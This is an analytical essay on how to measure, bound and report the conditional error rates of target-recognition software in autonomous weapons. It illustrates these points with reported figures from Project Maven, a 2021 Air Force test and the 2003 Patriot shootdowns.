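# Conditional reliability figures for autonomous perception in weapons: how to measure them, bound them and state their limits

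## What a reliability claim about a weapon's perception contains

Some weapons find targets for themselves. Their perception consists of sensors, such as cameras or radar, and software that uses the sensor data to classify objects, for example as military vehicles. It can miss real targets or classify harmless objects as targets. The rate of each error depends on the weather, the terrain, the viewing angle, the mix of objects in view and the enemy's efforts to hide or deceive. Conditional reliability is the probability of a correct result for a stated kind of object in stated circumstances. Developers who want to field such a weapon must produce these figures, and the officials who approve it must judge them.

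The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further operator input. Such weapons are older than the current interest in AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that Israel's Harpy drone could find and attack enemy radar transmitters in the early 1990s. It also describes the V2U, a Russian drone of 2025 that reportedly uses AI to perceive, select and engage targets with no operator involved. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

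### From the camera to the strike

A hypothetical loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an assigned area until it finds a target or its flight time runs out, can serve as an example. It carries one camera, and its software must distinguish self-propelled guns (artillery that moves on its own tracks or wheels) from civilian trucks. An evaluator needs to know which objects the munition meets, under what conditions, and what its software declares them to be, and can ignore its warhead and range.

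The chain starts with the camera, which records images of the ground. In detection, the software marks the patches of an image that seem to contain an object. Classification then gives each marked object a label, such as "self-propelled gun" or "truck". In target selection, a person or machine chooses an object to attack, after checking, for example, that it lies inside the permitted area. The last step, engagement, is the attack.

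An error early in the perception chain carries through to the end. If detection misses a gun under a tree, the classifier cannot label it. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, describe a domino effect among linked components and warn that the cause of an error can be hard to trace. The practical answer is to count results at the end of the chain, once per encounter. An encounter is one occasion on which the system observes one object and must classify it. A munition circling a truck may record hundreds of images of it, but these count as one encounter, and the resulting declaration is either right or wrong.

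Weapons differ in when a person can intervene. In what the Department of Defense calls a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the individual target or specific group of targets, and the weapon is meant to engage only those. In an operator-supervised weapon, the software selects and engages targets while an operator watches and can stop it. Without that supervision, nobody intervenes after activation. The imagined munition searches its area for self-propelled guns and dives on any it finds. It is autonomous even though a commander chose the area and the type of target, because under the directive a general class of targets is not a specific target group.

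A weapon's category of human control depends on how it is used as well as on its machinery. The US Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone, which its maker Anduril has marketed as having an operator "on the loop", meaning supervising it. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described tighter control, with the operator making the final decision on each engagement.

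The categories are not fixed either. The directive's definitions date from January 2023, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as a separate weapon system. A claim about perception can avoid this dispute, because the share of trucks that the software declares to be guns is the same whatever category the munition falls into. Conn and colleagues recommend assessing each autonomous capability separately instead of the weapon as a whole.

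The operator changes the consequence of an error. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish between direct and indirect harm. When an autonomous weapon identifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks unless something prevents it. When a system only advises, harm follows if a person accepts the false identification and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun also warn of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgment. An operator who has a few seconds to look at the same snowy image as the software may catch few of its errors. Perception therefore needs its own error rate, measured before any human check, and any claim that the check reduces errors must be tested too.

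### Errors with nothing broken

A dud fuze is a different kind of failure. The munition strikes without exploding, and an engineer who takes the fuze apart may find that it departs from its design, with a cracked joint or a corroded contact. Reliability practice developed around such parts. NAVSEA, the US Navy's command for ships and their systems, defines a part's reliability as the probability that it performs its specified purpose for the period intended.

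A munition may also mistake a truck for a gun even though its camera delivered a sharp image and its processor ran every instruction correctly. Inspecting the hardware would then reveal no fault, and replacing it would not prevent the error. Every other munition with the same software would probably make the same mistake about the same truck, whereas a corroded contact affects only one fuze unless the whole batch is bad. A fuze's success rate of 99 in 100 is therefore no evidence of how often the weapon will attack the wrong vehicle. The Department of Defense definition of failure covers both kinds of error, listing malfunctions and coding errors separately from decoys, spoofing and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

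Perception software of this kind usually contains a classifier that is trained on examples rather than given a written rule for what, say, a self-propelled gun looks like. Developers collect images, attach the correct label to each, and run a training procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program's outputs match most of the labels. The program learns whatever regularities separated the images of self-propelled guns from the others in that collection. Some will be features a person would use, such as a barrel or a turret, but others may be coincidences in the images collected.

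Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, list several failure causes that go back to this process, and each has a plain counterpart in the munition:

- Covariate shift means that the inputs in use differ from those in training. The developers photographed vehicles in summer, and the munition flies in January.
- Label noise means wrong labels in the training set. Someone marked a batch of trucks under tarpaulins as guns.
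- Shortcut learning means that the classifier relies on something that merely accompanied the right answer. If most pictures of guns came from firing ranges, churned earth may count as evidence of a gun, and a truck on a muddy building site is then in trouble.
- Miscalibration means that the scores the software attaches to its outputs do not match how often it is right.

None of these will necessarily show up in a test. If the test images come from the same summer and firing ranges as the training images, the classifier will do well on them. Conn and colleagues make the related point that in facial recognition, a dataset that is not granular enough limits testing, and that finer data require more time and money.

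### What engineers mean by reliability

The standard definition of reliability predates machine learning. SEBoK's *Reliability (glossary)* (2025), an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, defines it as the probability that a system does what it is meant to do, "under stated conditions", for a set period without failing. According to the entry, someone must therefore define the function, state the operating conditions, define what counts as a failure, and specify a time scale.

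The time scale can be hours, but SEBoK also allows cycles of operation, miles, landings or any other measure that fits how the system fails. For perception the natural unit is the encounter, because the software can be wrong about each object the munition meets. A reliability figure per flight hour would depend on the number of vehicles on the road that day as well as on the quality of the software.

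The definition of reliability already includes "stated conditions", so a figure without them is incomplete, and asking a developer for them does not impose a special standard on AI. Pan and colleagues apply the same approach to AI systems. They hold that a valid reliability claim needs a defined failure, a specified operating envelope and documented evidence, and that average benchmark accuracy measures only what a system is capable of.

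NAVSEA refers to the operating conditions "encountered", whereas SEBoK refers to "stated" conditions. The two may be close for a microchip in a sealed box, but they can differ widely for a camera over a battlefield, where the enemy and the weather determine much of what the munition encounters. A tester can measure performance only under conditions that somebody has stated and reproduced. No amount of test-range data can show by itself whether the weapon will meet those conditions in use.

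### Probability, bounds and scores

A probability, as testers use the word, is a long-run share. To give the munition a 3 percent probability of declaring a truck to be a gun is to expect about 3 such errors in every 100 encounters with trucks, over many encounters. A conditional probability restricts the count to cases that meet a condition. In symbols,

P(declared a gun | civilian truck, snow, daylight, steep viewing angle)

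where the bar means "given". To estimate it, testers set aside every encounter that does not fit what stands to the right of the bar and take the share of errors among the rest. A combination such as snow, daylight and a steep angle is a cell. What stands on each side of the bar matters a great deal: the chance that a truck draws the declaration "gun" is not the chance that an object declared a gun is a truck.

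Suppose testers fly the munition's camera over 200 civilian trucks in that cell, in independent encounters, and the software declares 6 of them to be guns. The estimated error rate is 6 divided by 200, or 3 percent. The true rate may well differ, because another 200 trucks might have produced 3 errors or 10. An upper confidence bound accounts for this by putting a ceiling on the true rate. For 6 errors in 200, the usual exact method gives a ceiling of about 5.8 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

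The 95 percent confidence level describes how often the method gives a correct bound. If the testers repeated the whole trial many times, with 200 fresh trucks each time, and computed a new bound after each, at least 95 percent of those bounds would lie at or above the true rate. Saying that there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate is below 5.8 percent is a different claim. It is a statement of belief, and it depends on what the assessor believed before the trial. Some work on safety openly uses confidence in this second sense. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) treats confidence as the assessor's own, and derives the smallest confidence in an upper bound that is consistent with a few stated prior beliefs. Either usage is defensible, but a claim should make clear which one it follows.

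Bounds are useful when there is a requirement to meet. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on object detection with laser sensors, computes upper and lower bounds on an error measure in each condition. A performance target is applicable in that condition if the upper bound is at or below the permitted rate, and not applicable if the lower bound is above it. Otherwise, the outcome is "not determined". Suppose the munition's permitted error rate is 5 percent. Six errors in 200 trucks give an estimate of 3 percent, but the bounds run from about 1.3 to 5.8 percent, with 95 percent confidence at each end, so the trial does not show whether the munition meets the requirement. Twelve errors in 400 trucks would give the same estimate but an upper bound of about 4.8 percent, which is low enough to meet it. These calculations assume that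 the encounters are independent and that the test set is separate from any data the developers used to tune the system.

The classifier also attaches a confidence score to each label, perhaps 0.97 for "self-propelled gun". It computes this score from the same learned numbers as the label, so all six of the misclassified trucks could have had scores of 0.97. A confidence bound, by contrast, is based on a count of the classifier's mistakes, made by people who knew what each object really was.

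Scores also change with the conditions. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tracked the probability that a set of models assigned to a stop sign. It fluctuated badly over time in rain at night. In heavy rain with the sign partly hidden, individual models probably alternated between very low confidence and sudden detections that may have been spurious. A score can still be useful, for instance if the munition declares nothing when the score falls below a threshold, but how often the software is wrong above that threshold again has to be measured cell by cell.

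### The five parts of a complete claim

For the trial over snow, a complete claim might read like this:

> In 200 independent encounters with civilian trucks, on snow, in daylight and at a steep viewing angle, the perception software classified 6 trucks as self-propelled guns. The estimated false-target rate is 3.0 percent, with an upper 95 percent confidence bound of 5.8 percent. The claim applies only to these conditions, this camera, this software version and the truck types tested. It does not cover disguised vehicles.

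It has five parts.

1. The error counted. Here it is the false-target rate, the share of non-targets that the software declares as targets. The miss rate, the share of real targets it fails to declare, needs a claim of its own, because software that never declared anything would have a perfect false-target rate and be useless. The Department of Defense directive makes the same allowance when it notes that minimizing failure does not mean never engaging targets. Adding the two errors together loses the distinction. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* models false negatives and false positives separately but places its bound on their sum, which for a weapon would put a missed gun and a truck under attack on the same footing.

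2. The conditions. These are the cell and the kind of object, in enough detail that another team could reproduce the trial. "Winter" would not do.

3. The estimate, with the counts behind it. Six in 200 and 60 in 2,000 are both 3 percent, and they are very different amounts of evidence.

4. The bound and its confidence level. This is the figure to hold against a requirement, since the estimate alone gives no idea of how wrong it might be.

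5. The limits outside which nothing is claimed. For an untested cell the claim is silent, which is not the same as a finding that the software fails there. Limits also cover the system itself. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence stays valid only while the conditions remain materially unchanged, and that a change to the model calls for retesting whatever it affects. The Department of Defense applies a similar rule to approvals: a substantial change in algorithms, operating environments, target sets or expected countermeasures can send an autonomous weapon back for a new senior review. Sometimes the results themselves supply a limit. *REBAR* (2026), a simulation benchmark for military autonomy, scores object detection, classification of bystanders and classification of adversaries separately, along with success in the mission. The agent it tested had a high rate of task success. It did poorly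 at holding back from marking targets near civilians, even in the easier settings, and the paper concludes that it should not be deployed where civilian bystanders are likely.

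## Why one overall figure misleads

A few accuracy figures for military target recognition are well known from press reports. Most lack several of the five parts and consist of a percentage and a few words about the circumstances. They still show how much accuracy can change with the circumstances.

### The Air Force test of 2021

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a recent test of an experimental target recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well in ideal conditions, using data from one sensor that viewed the ground at an angle and searched for a single surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson put its accuracy on the new data at "maybe about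 25 percent", although the program assigned its answers 90 percent confidence. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it is impossible to tell from the result which change lowered the accuracy. To find out, testers would have to vary one at a time, for instance by flying the original sensor at the steep angle over a single missile. Defense One gives neither the number of trials nor the accuracy under the original conditions, so the size of the drop is unknown. It is also unclear what counted as accurate. A program that finds one missile in a group of four could score 25 percent, and so could one that finds all four but mislabels three.

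Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator whom Defense One cites, calls such software brittle and attributes this to training data that contain too much of one kind of image or one vantage point. A maker of driverless cars can send out more cars to collect missing images, but an air force may have a great deal of overhead imagery and very little else, and it cannot photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from whatever angle it likes. Developers partly fill the gap with artificial images generated from real ones. A team that has no steep-angle images for training probably has none for testing either.

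Anyone who trusted the 90 percent figure would have expected 10 errors in 100 outputs and got 75. Accepting only high-scoring outputs might not have helped much, since the wrong answers evidently had high scores too.

The story has also changed in retelling. Air Force Times reported in 2026 that the program scored roughly 25 percent "in real conditions", but Simpson had described a test with a second sensor, which did not measure the program's accuracy in the field.

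### Project Maven: 84, 60 and 30 percent

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video with machine learning. It grew into the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that US commands now use around the world. Its best-known accuracy figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report, and accounts of that report disagree about what the figures measure.

A news report on Nordot from spring 2024 says that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time across various types of imagery, while the Maven software manages about 60 percent, and about 30 percent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* applies the 84 and 60 percent to "objects" in general. Air Force Times gives 60 percent as Maven's overall accuracy and "below 30%" as its accuracy in adverse conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. The Nordot version is the safest to use because its claims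 are the narrowest. None of the three accounts says how well soldiers do in snow, so their 84 percent can't be fairly compared with Maven's 30 percent. The accounts also don't say how often Maven mistakes something else for a tank.

Even the 60 percent is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of conditions in the test images, because quite different systems could produce it. Suppose it is an average that includes snow. If a tenth of the images showed snow, the software must have been right on about 63 percent of the rest, but if four tenths did, it must have been right on 80 percent of the rest.

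Newer figures came out in 2026 with a book on Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, but they mostly describe older events. In an interview with The Wire China, Manson says that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30 percent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was green. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the book, gives 70 percent in Afghanistan and 30 percent in the Philippines. In Ukraine in 2022, detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 percent, and recovered only after the Americans collected new satellite images of Russian tanks and had the vendors retrain the software. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that the software had not been adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks.

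The Army has measured Maven more often than these scattered numbers suggest. In 2024 Brigadier General John Cogbill of the 18th Airborne Corps, which does most of the testing, described checks every 90 days against a 2020 baseline. AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that Cogbill graded the system "C" and said it improved each time, but gives no percentages. In 2026 Air Force Times was still using the 2024 figures in the present tense, though the software may have changed in the intervening two years.

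Reports from Maven's first months also give very different figures. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports about 80 percent accuracy on people, vehicles and buildings one week into combat trials in the Middle East. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, recounts from Manson's book that more than half of the software's detections in Somalia were wrong. The two reports may be compatible, because one percentage could be a share of the objects present and the other a share of the detections made.

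A general verdict on computer vision can hide differences between tasks. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026), by a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces intelligence from imagery, argues that computer vision is mature and that institutions are holding it back. That may well be right for the two functions Pierson has in mind, spotting changes over wide areas and following objects over time. But Pierson notes in a footnote that an analyst often needs to know only whether something is a tank or a truck, while targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, two Russian tanks. For that finer distinction, Pierson adds, good labeled data are hard to get, and models trained on a fixed dataset can quickly go out of date.

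### The same weapon at 92.8 and 67.6 percent

Suppose the imagined munition classifies objects correctly 97 percent of the time in clear weather and 55 percent of the time in snow. Its developer tests it in 1,000 encounters, 100 of them in snow. The munition gets 873 of the 900 clear-weather encounters right and 55 of the 100 in snow, for a total of 928, or 92.8 percent.

The munition then goes to a front where 70 percent of encounters take place in snow. Out of 1,000 encounters, it now gets 291 right in clear weather and 385 right in snow, for a total of 676, or 67.6 percent. Errors have risen from 72 per thousand in the test to 324, although the software and its accuracy in each kind of weather have not changed.

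More testing of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. With 10,000 encounters in the original proportions, the confidence bounds would lie within about half a percentage point of 92.8, but they would apply only to use in which a tenth of encounters are in snow. The problem was already visible in the original test data, where 45 of the 72 errors came from the 100 encounters in snow. The developer lost that information by adding the two groups together.

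Like the weather, the base rate, which is the share of real guns among the objects in view, can change the overall figure. The enemy can change it too, and has a reason to seek out the conditions in which the munition does badly. If gun crews move mainly when it snows, most encounters with guns will happen in snow even in a fairly dry winter. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives against targets that are not camouflaged. A test on uncovered vehicles would give a figure only for those offensives.

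### A better system with a lower score

Averages can also rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose two companies offer software for the munition, and each reports one overall score from its own trials.

| | Correct in clear weather | Correct in snow | Test mix | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 98% | 60% | half clear, half snow | 79% |
| System B | 95% | 50% | nine parts clear, one part snow | 90.5% |

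System A scores higher than System B in both clear weather and snow, so it would make fewer errors wherever the two flew together, yet B's overall score is 11.5 points higher. This is because half of A's test took place in snow, where the task is harder, compared with a tenth of B's. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. With the test mixes swapped, A would score 94.2 percent and B would score 72.5 percent.

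A developer can raise an overall score by adding sunny days to the test, which costs much less than improving the software, while a developer who tests honestly in bad weather looks worse. A buyer who sees only 79 and 90.5 cannot tell whether the higher score comes from better software or more sunny days.

Putting both systems through the same trials removes the reversal, but which one scores higher may still depend on the mix of conditions. A System C that is right 99 percent of the time in clear weather and 40 percent in snow would beat A only where snow makes up less than about 5 percent of encounters. A buyer therefore has to know where the munition will fly before choosing between them.

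### Reliable for what, where and in whose hands

The philosopher Nathan Wood makes a more general case against overall figures in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*. He argues that a weapon can be called reliable or unreliable only for a given task, user and place. He is responding to the argument that autonomous weapons are too unreliable to be used lawfully because they cannot dependably tell combatants from civilians.

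Wood's main example is a rifle, whose reliability he defines as narrowly as possible, as how seldom it jams. A rifle may jam less in a temperate forest than in a swamp, and less in a swamp than in a sandy desert. A sandstorm can change the jam rate within an hour. The user also matters, because a trained marine clears sand from the breech and a novice may not. To show that the task matters too, Wood uses anti-radiation missiles, which home in on the strongest radio source in their field of view. They do this predictably, and where civilian transmitters are also present, they will just as predictably attack some of those. Wood regards using the missiles there as negligent, even though they are working as designed.

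The argument holds for place and task, and the Maven figures support it. The reliability a commander needs also depends on place and task. In Bateman and Manson, Manson relays an argument that software able to tell only that some vessel is present might be good enough in a declared war zone at sea, where civilian ships have had time to leave, but would not be good enough in a city.

Wood uses the missile example to shift the blame from the machine to the people who launched it, which may be fair. But if the missile attacks civilian transmitters in a third of its encounters with them, the official approving its use there needs that figure, whoever is at fault.

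The point about users applies least well to perception. A rifleman can look after the rifle while using it, but nobody can do the same for the imagined munition after launch, and its software will give the same label to the same image whoever launched it. Users still affect the result beforehand, when they choose the area and the hour, clean the lens and load the right software version, and a claim can include all of these in its stated conditions. Where an operator supervises the weapon in flight, the operator's skill affects the result directly, and testers can measure that effect in trials with ordinary crews.

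Wood also writes that everything is contextual. Taken literally, that would rule out measurement, since no two snowfalls are alike and results from one could not be applied to the next. Testers have to treat some situations as similar enough to count together. Wood does not deny this, and grants that rigorous testing yields detailed assessments of how a system functions. His argument therefore defeats the single figure but not conditional ones. It also applies to manufacturers' claims, because if "autonomous weapons are unreliable" is too broad to mean much, so is a manufacturer's statement that its weapon is reliable.

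### High scores and uneven performance in general AI models

The problem persists in current general-purpose AI models, though they are far more capable than the software in the Maven reports. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 such models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8 percent on a stricter measure, the probability that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers in all.

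Some of that drop is arithmetic, because one error in 16 fails the whole family. The same rule magnifies small differences between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the strict measure.

The pattern of errors is more informative than one overall figure. If Astra's errors fell at random, its single-try score of 97.8 percent would give it about a 70 percent chance of 16 correct answers in a row. It managed this 92.4 percent of the time because its errors were concentrated in a few questions. Four tries at the same question all succeeded 97.5 percent of the time, all failed 2.1 percent of the time, and gave mixed results only 0.4 percent of the time. Across the 18 models, consistent failures accounted for roughly half of the shortfall, and varying answers to the same question accounted for the other half. When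 one of the top 12 models had any failure in a family of four near-identical questions, it usually had trouble with exactly one and solved the other three every time.

An overall score also hides differences between types of task. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a strict score of 80.5 percent overall, but 97.5 percent on mathematical and symbolic tasks and 69.9 percent on vision, with the other categories in between. Errors of visual perception made up 73 percent of all wrong answers. People, by contrast, were most accurate on the vision questions and least accurate on the mathematical ones, so an evaluator's own sense of which images are hard is a poor guide to where software will fail.

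These numbers do not carry over to weapons. The models are general question-answering systems, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a preliminary panel had got wrong, which makes the test harder than everyday use. People also made mistakes, with individual answers to the original questions in the final set right 90.8 percent of the time. The study does show that a system can score in the high nineties on single tries and still fail consistently on particular easy inputs. A munition whose software always mistakes one model of truck for a gun could have such a score too.

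### When a single figure is enough

People keep using overall figures because they need them. A buyer with five bids wants to rank them. People writing a contract need a threshold that the product either meets or misses, and if they set forty, each one could be disputed. A commander with a minute to decide will not read a table. Overall figures also have a statistical advantage, because pooling every trial gives a tight bound. Splitting the same trials across forty conditions leaves few in each, and some conditions will look bad by chance alone.

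One overall figure is adequate if accuracy hardly varies between conditions. If the munition had scored 97 percent in clear weather and 95 percent in snow, its overall accuracy would stay within that range for any mix of the two. Establishing this still requires measuring each condition separately. An overall figure can also predict the total number of errors over a long campaign, provided that the mix of conditions in testing matches the mix in use. Even then, the 92.8 percent figure is badly wrong for any day when it snows.

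Another reasonable use of an overall figure is tracking one system over time. The 90-day checks at the 18th Airborne Corps could serve that purpose if the test images stayed comparable from one round to the next. If analysts score whatever imagery comes in, an improvement between February and May may be due to the spring thaw rather than a change in the system.

A contract can still set a single requirement if it applies to the worst condition instead of the average, such as "at least 90 percent correct in every listed condition". The munition that is 97 percent correct in sun and 55 percent correct in snow fails that requirement, and adding more sunny test days does not change the result. A hurried commander can also be given a single figure, but it has to be the one for the current weather, which in snow is 55 percent.

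## Choosing the error to count and what to divide it by

A figure such as 55 percent correct in snow specifies the weather but combines missed guns with trucks mistaken for guns. An evaluator has to choose which of these errors to count and what to divide the count by. The divisor matters because the same few trucks mistaken for guns can be a tiny share of the trucks on the road and half of the objects attacked.

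### Three rates from one table

Suppose the munition's software observes 500 self-propelled guns and 500 civilian trucks, and the testers know which is which. Each encounter has one of four outcomes.

| | Declared a gun | Not declared a gun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-propelled gun | 475 (correct) | 25 (missed targets) | 500 |
| Civilian truck | 5 (false targets) | 495 (correct) | 500 |
| Total | 480 | 520 | 1,000 |

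A gun counts as missed whether the software called it a truck or never noticed it.

The miss rate, P(not declared | gun), is the 25 missed guns divided by the 500 guns present, or 5 percent. A commander who sends munitions against an artillery battery asks for this rate because it is the share of guns the software will leave unattacked.

The false-target rate, P(declared | truck), is the 5 trucks wrongly declared divided by the 500 trucks present, or 1 percent. This is the relevant rate for a civilian who has to drive past, because it is the chance that the software mistakes their truck for a gun.

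Precision is the chance that an object the software declares to be a gun really is one, or P(gun | declared). Here, 475 of the 480 declarations were correct, so precision is 99 percent. A lawyer advising on an attack needs this figure because the law of war obliges attackers to do what is feasible to verify their targets.

In this table, the 5 trucks are 1 percent of the trucks and about 1 percent of the declarations. The two shares are close only because the trial had as many guns as trucks.

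Ordinary wording can leave it unclear what an error rate is divided by. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull imagines a loitering weapon that identifies armored vehicles with 99 percent accuracy but mistakes school buses for them "ten percent of the time". That could mean that the weapon misidentifies a tenth of the buses or that a tenth of its attacks are on buses. Trumbull then specifies one of every ten school buses that the weapon detects, so the figure is a false-target rate.

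The rates also differ in how hard they are to measure. Testers can measure precision by checking only the objects the software marked as guns, but to measure a miss rate they must know about every gun in the area, including those the software missed. Precision is therefore the easiest rate for armies to collect in wartime, but it also carries over worst from one place to another.

### Scarce targets and Bayes' rule

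Now suppose the munition flies over a road where only 10 of 1,000 vehicles are guns and the rest are trucks. The same software still misses 5 percent of guns and mistakes 1 percent of trucks for guns. On average it declares 9.5 of the 10 guns and 9.9 of the 990 trucks to be guns. Precision falls from 99 percent to about 49 percent, so slightly more than half of the objects it would attack are trucks.

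Bayes' rule gives this result for any base rate:

P(gun | declared) = P(declared | gun) × P(gun) ÷ [P(declared | gun) × P(gun) + P(declared | truck) × P(truck)]

For the road, the numerator is 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. The denominator is 0.0095 + (0.01 × 0.99) = 0.0194, so the ratio is 0.49.

The same rule is easier to use as odds. The software declares 95 percent of guns and 1 percent of trucks to be guns, so a declaration multiplies the odds that an object is a gun by 95. On the road, those odds rise from 1 to 99 to 95 to 99, slightly worse than even. Where half the vehicles are guns, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 95 to 1. Precision reaches 90 percent when about one vehicle in 12 is a gun.

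Plain accuracy, the share of all encounters that end correctly, hides the problem. On the road with 10 guns, about 98.96 percent of encounters end correctly, slightly fewer than the 99 percent that would if the munition's software were switched off and it declared nothing.

A range test cannot supply the base rate, because testers decide how many guns to put on the range. Somebody has to estimate it for the actual area, perhaps only roughly. If intelligence officers can say only that guns make up between 1 and 5 percent of the vehicles, precision is between 49 and 83 percent. A developer should therefore report the miss rate and the false-target rate, and let whoever can estimate the base rate in the area calculate precision.

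Commanders can also change the mix of objects the weapon encounters. Trumbull suggests flying the imagined weapon at night and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, where most buses are parked at night. This would reduce the number of buses it encounters without making the software any better at recognizing them. If the weapon encountered 10 armored vehicles and 100 buses, about half of the objects it declared to be armored vehicles would be buses. If it encountered only one bus, that share would fall to about 1 percent.

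### Moving the threshold

The software declares a gun when its confidence score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold removes some false targets, but it also makes the software miss real guns with middling scores. The table gives invented results for three settings of the same software, the middle one being the setting used so far.

| Threshold | Miss rate | False-target rate | Precision, 10 guns in 1,000 | Precision, 500 guns in 1,000 |
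|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2% | 4% | 20% | 96% |
| 0.80 | 5% | 1% | 49% | 99% |
| 0.95 | 20% | 0.1% | 89% | 99.9% |

Which setting is best depends on how bad each error is and on how common the guns are. Suppose a commander judges attacking a truck to be five times as bad as missing a gun, so a false target counts as 5 points and a missed gun as 1. With 10 guns in 1,000 vehicles, the middle setting produces 0.5 missed guns and 9.9 false targets, for a total of about 50 points. The strict setting produces 2 missed guns and about one false target, for a total of about 7. With 500 guns, the middle setting is better, with a total of 50 against about 103 for the strict setting, which misses 100 guns. The law of war does not reduce to a ratio of this kind, and no test can determine one. But any threshold implies such a ratio, so the people who set the threshold ought to know the ratio it implies.

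A claim must state its threshold as well as its software version, because changing either can change the error rates. If a developer quotes the miss rate at a threshold of 0.50 and the false-target rate at 0.95, no single threshold gives both rates. An operator who lowers the threshold because few targets have appeared that day also changes the weapon's error rates from those it had when it passed the trial.

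### Frames, encounters, engagements and missions

What testers count as one trial can change a percentage as much as which error they count. In a hypothetical test, they fly the munition ten times without a warhead, so that a declaration does not end the flight. Each flight passes 10 trucks and one gun. The camera records 300 video frames of each vehicle, and the munition declares a gun once ten frames in a row are labelled "gun". Across the ten flights, it correctly declares 9 of the 10 guns. It also declares 3 trucks to be guns, each on a different flight, and each of those trucks was mislabelled in 100 of its 300 frames. The other 97 trucks were labelled correctly in every frame.

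| Unit of trial | Errors | Divided by | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video frame | 300 mislabeled frames | 30,000 frames of trucks | 1% |
| Encounter | 3 trucks declared guns | 100 trucks | 3% |
| Engagement | 3 declarations of trucks | 12 declarations | 25% |
| Mission | 3 flights with a false target | 10 flights | 30% |

All four are true of the same trial. A manufacturer would probably prefer the first and a critic the last.

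The frame is the usual unit in computer vision, but it is the least informative of these for a weapon. If the 300 bad frames had been isolated, with a few for each truck, no truck would have had ten in a row and the munition would have declared no false targets. If they had come in runs of exactly ten, they would have produced 30 false targets. A frame error rate of 1 percent is therefore compatible with anything from 0 to 30 false targets per 100 trucks. Successive frames of one truck are also nearly identical, so the 30,000 frames are much weaker evidence than 30,000 independent images would be.

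The engagement rate is one minus precision if every declaration leads to an attack, and it changes with the base rate. Had each flight passed 100 trucks instead of 10, the software would have declared about 30 trucks along with its 9 guns, and the engagement rate would have been 77 percent. The mission rate would also have risen, but the encounter rate would have stayed at about 3 percent. An analyst can work out the engagement and mission rates from the encounter rate and an estimate of the traffic, but can't work out the encounter rate from the other two without knowing what traffic the missions met.

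### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries destroyed two allied aircraft, killing three crew members. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army study of how the system and its crews worked together, reports that the system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

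Enemy missiles were far scarcer than friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted 9 engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days and some 41,000 sorties by coalition aircraft, or more than 4,000 sorties for each engagement. With about 60 Patriot fire units in the region, the Board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. It concluded that with so many observations, "even very-low-probability failures" could lead to shootdowns.

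The record supports several very different error rates:

- Per engagement, 2 of the 11 by US units hit friendly aircraft, or 18 percent. Hawley reports that this rate prompted the general in charge of Army air defense training to ask for the study.
- Per friendly sortie, the rate was 2 in 41,000, or about 1 in 20,000.
- Per possible observation, it was probably 1 in a million or lower.
- The miss rate was zero, since Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending.

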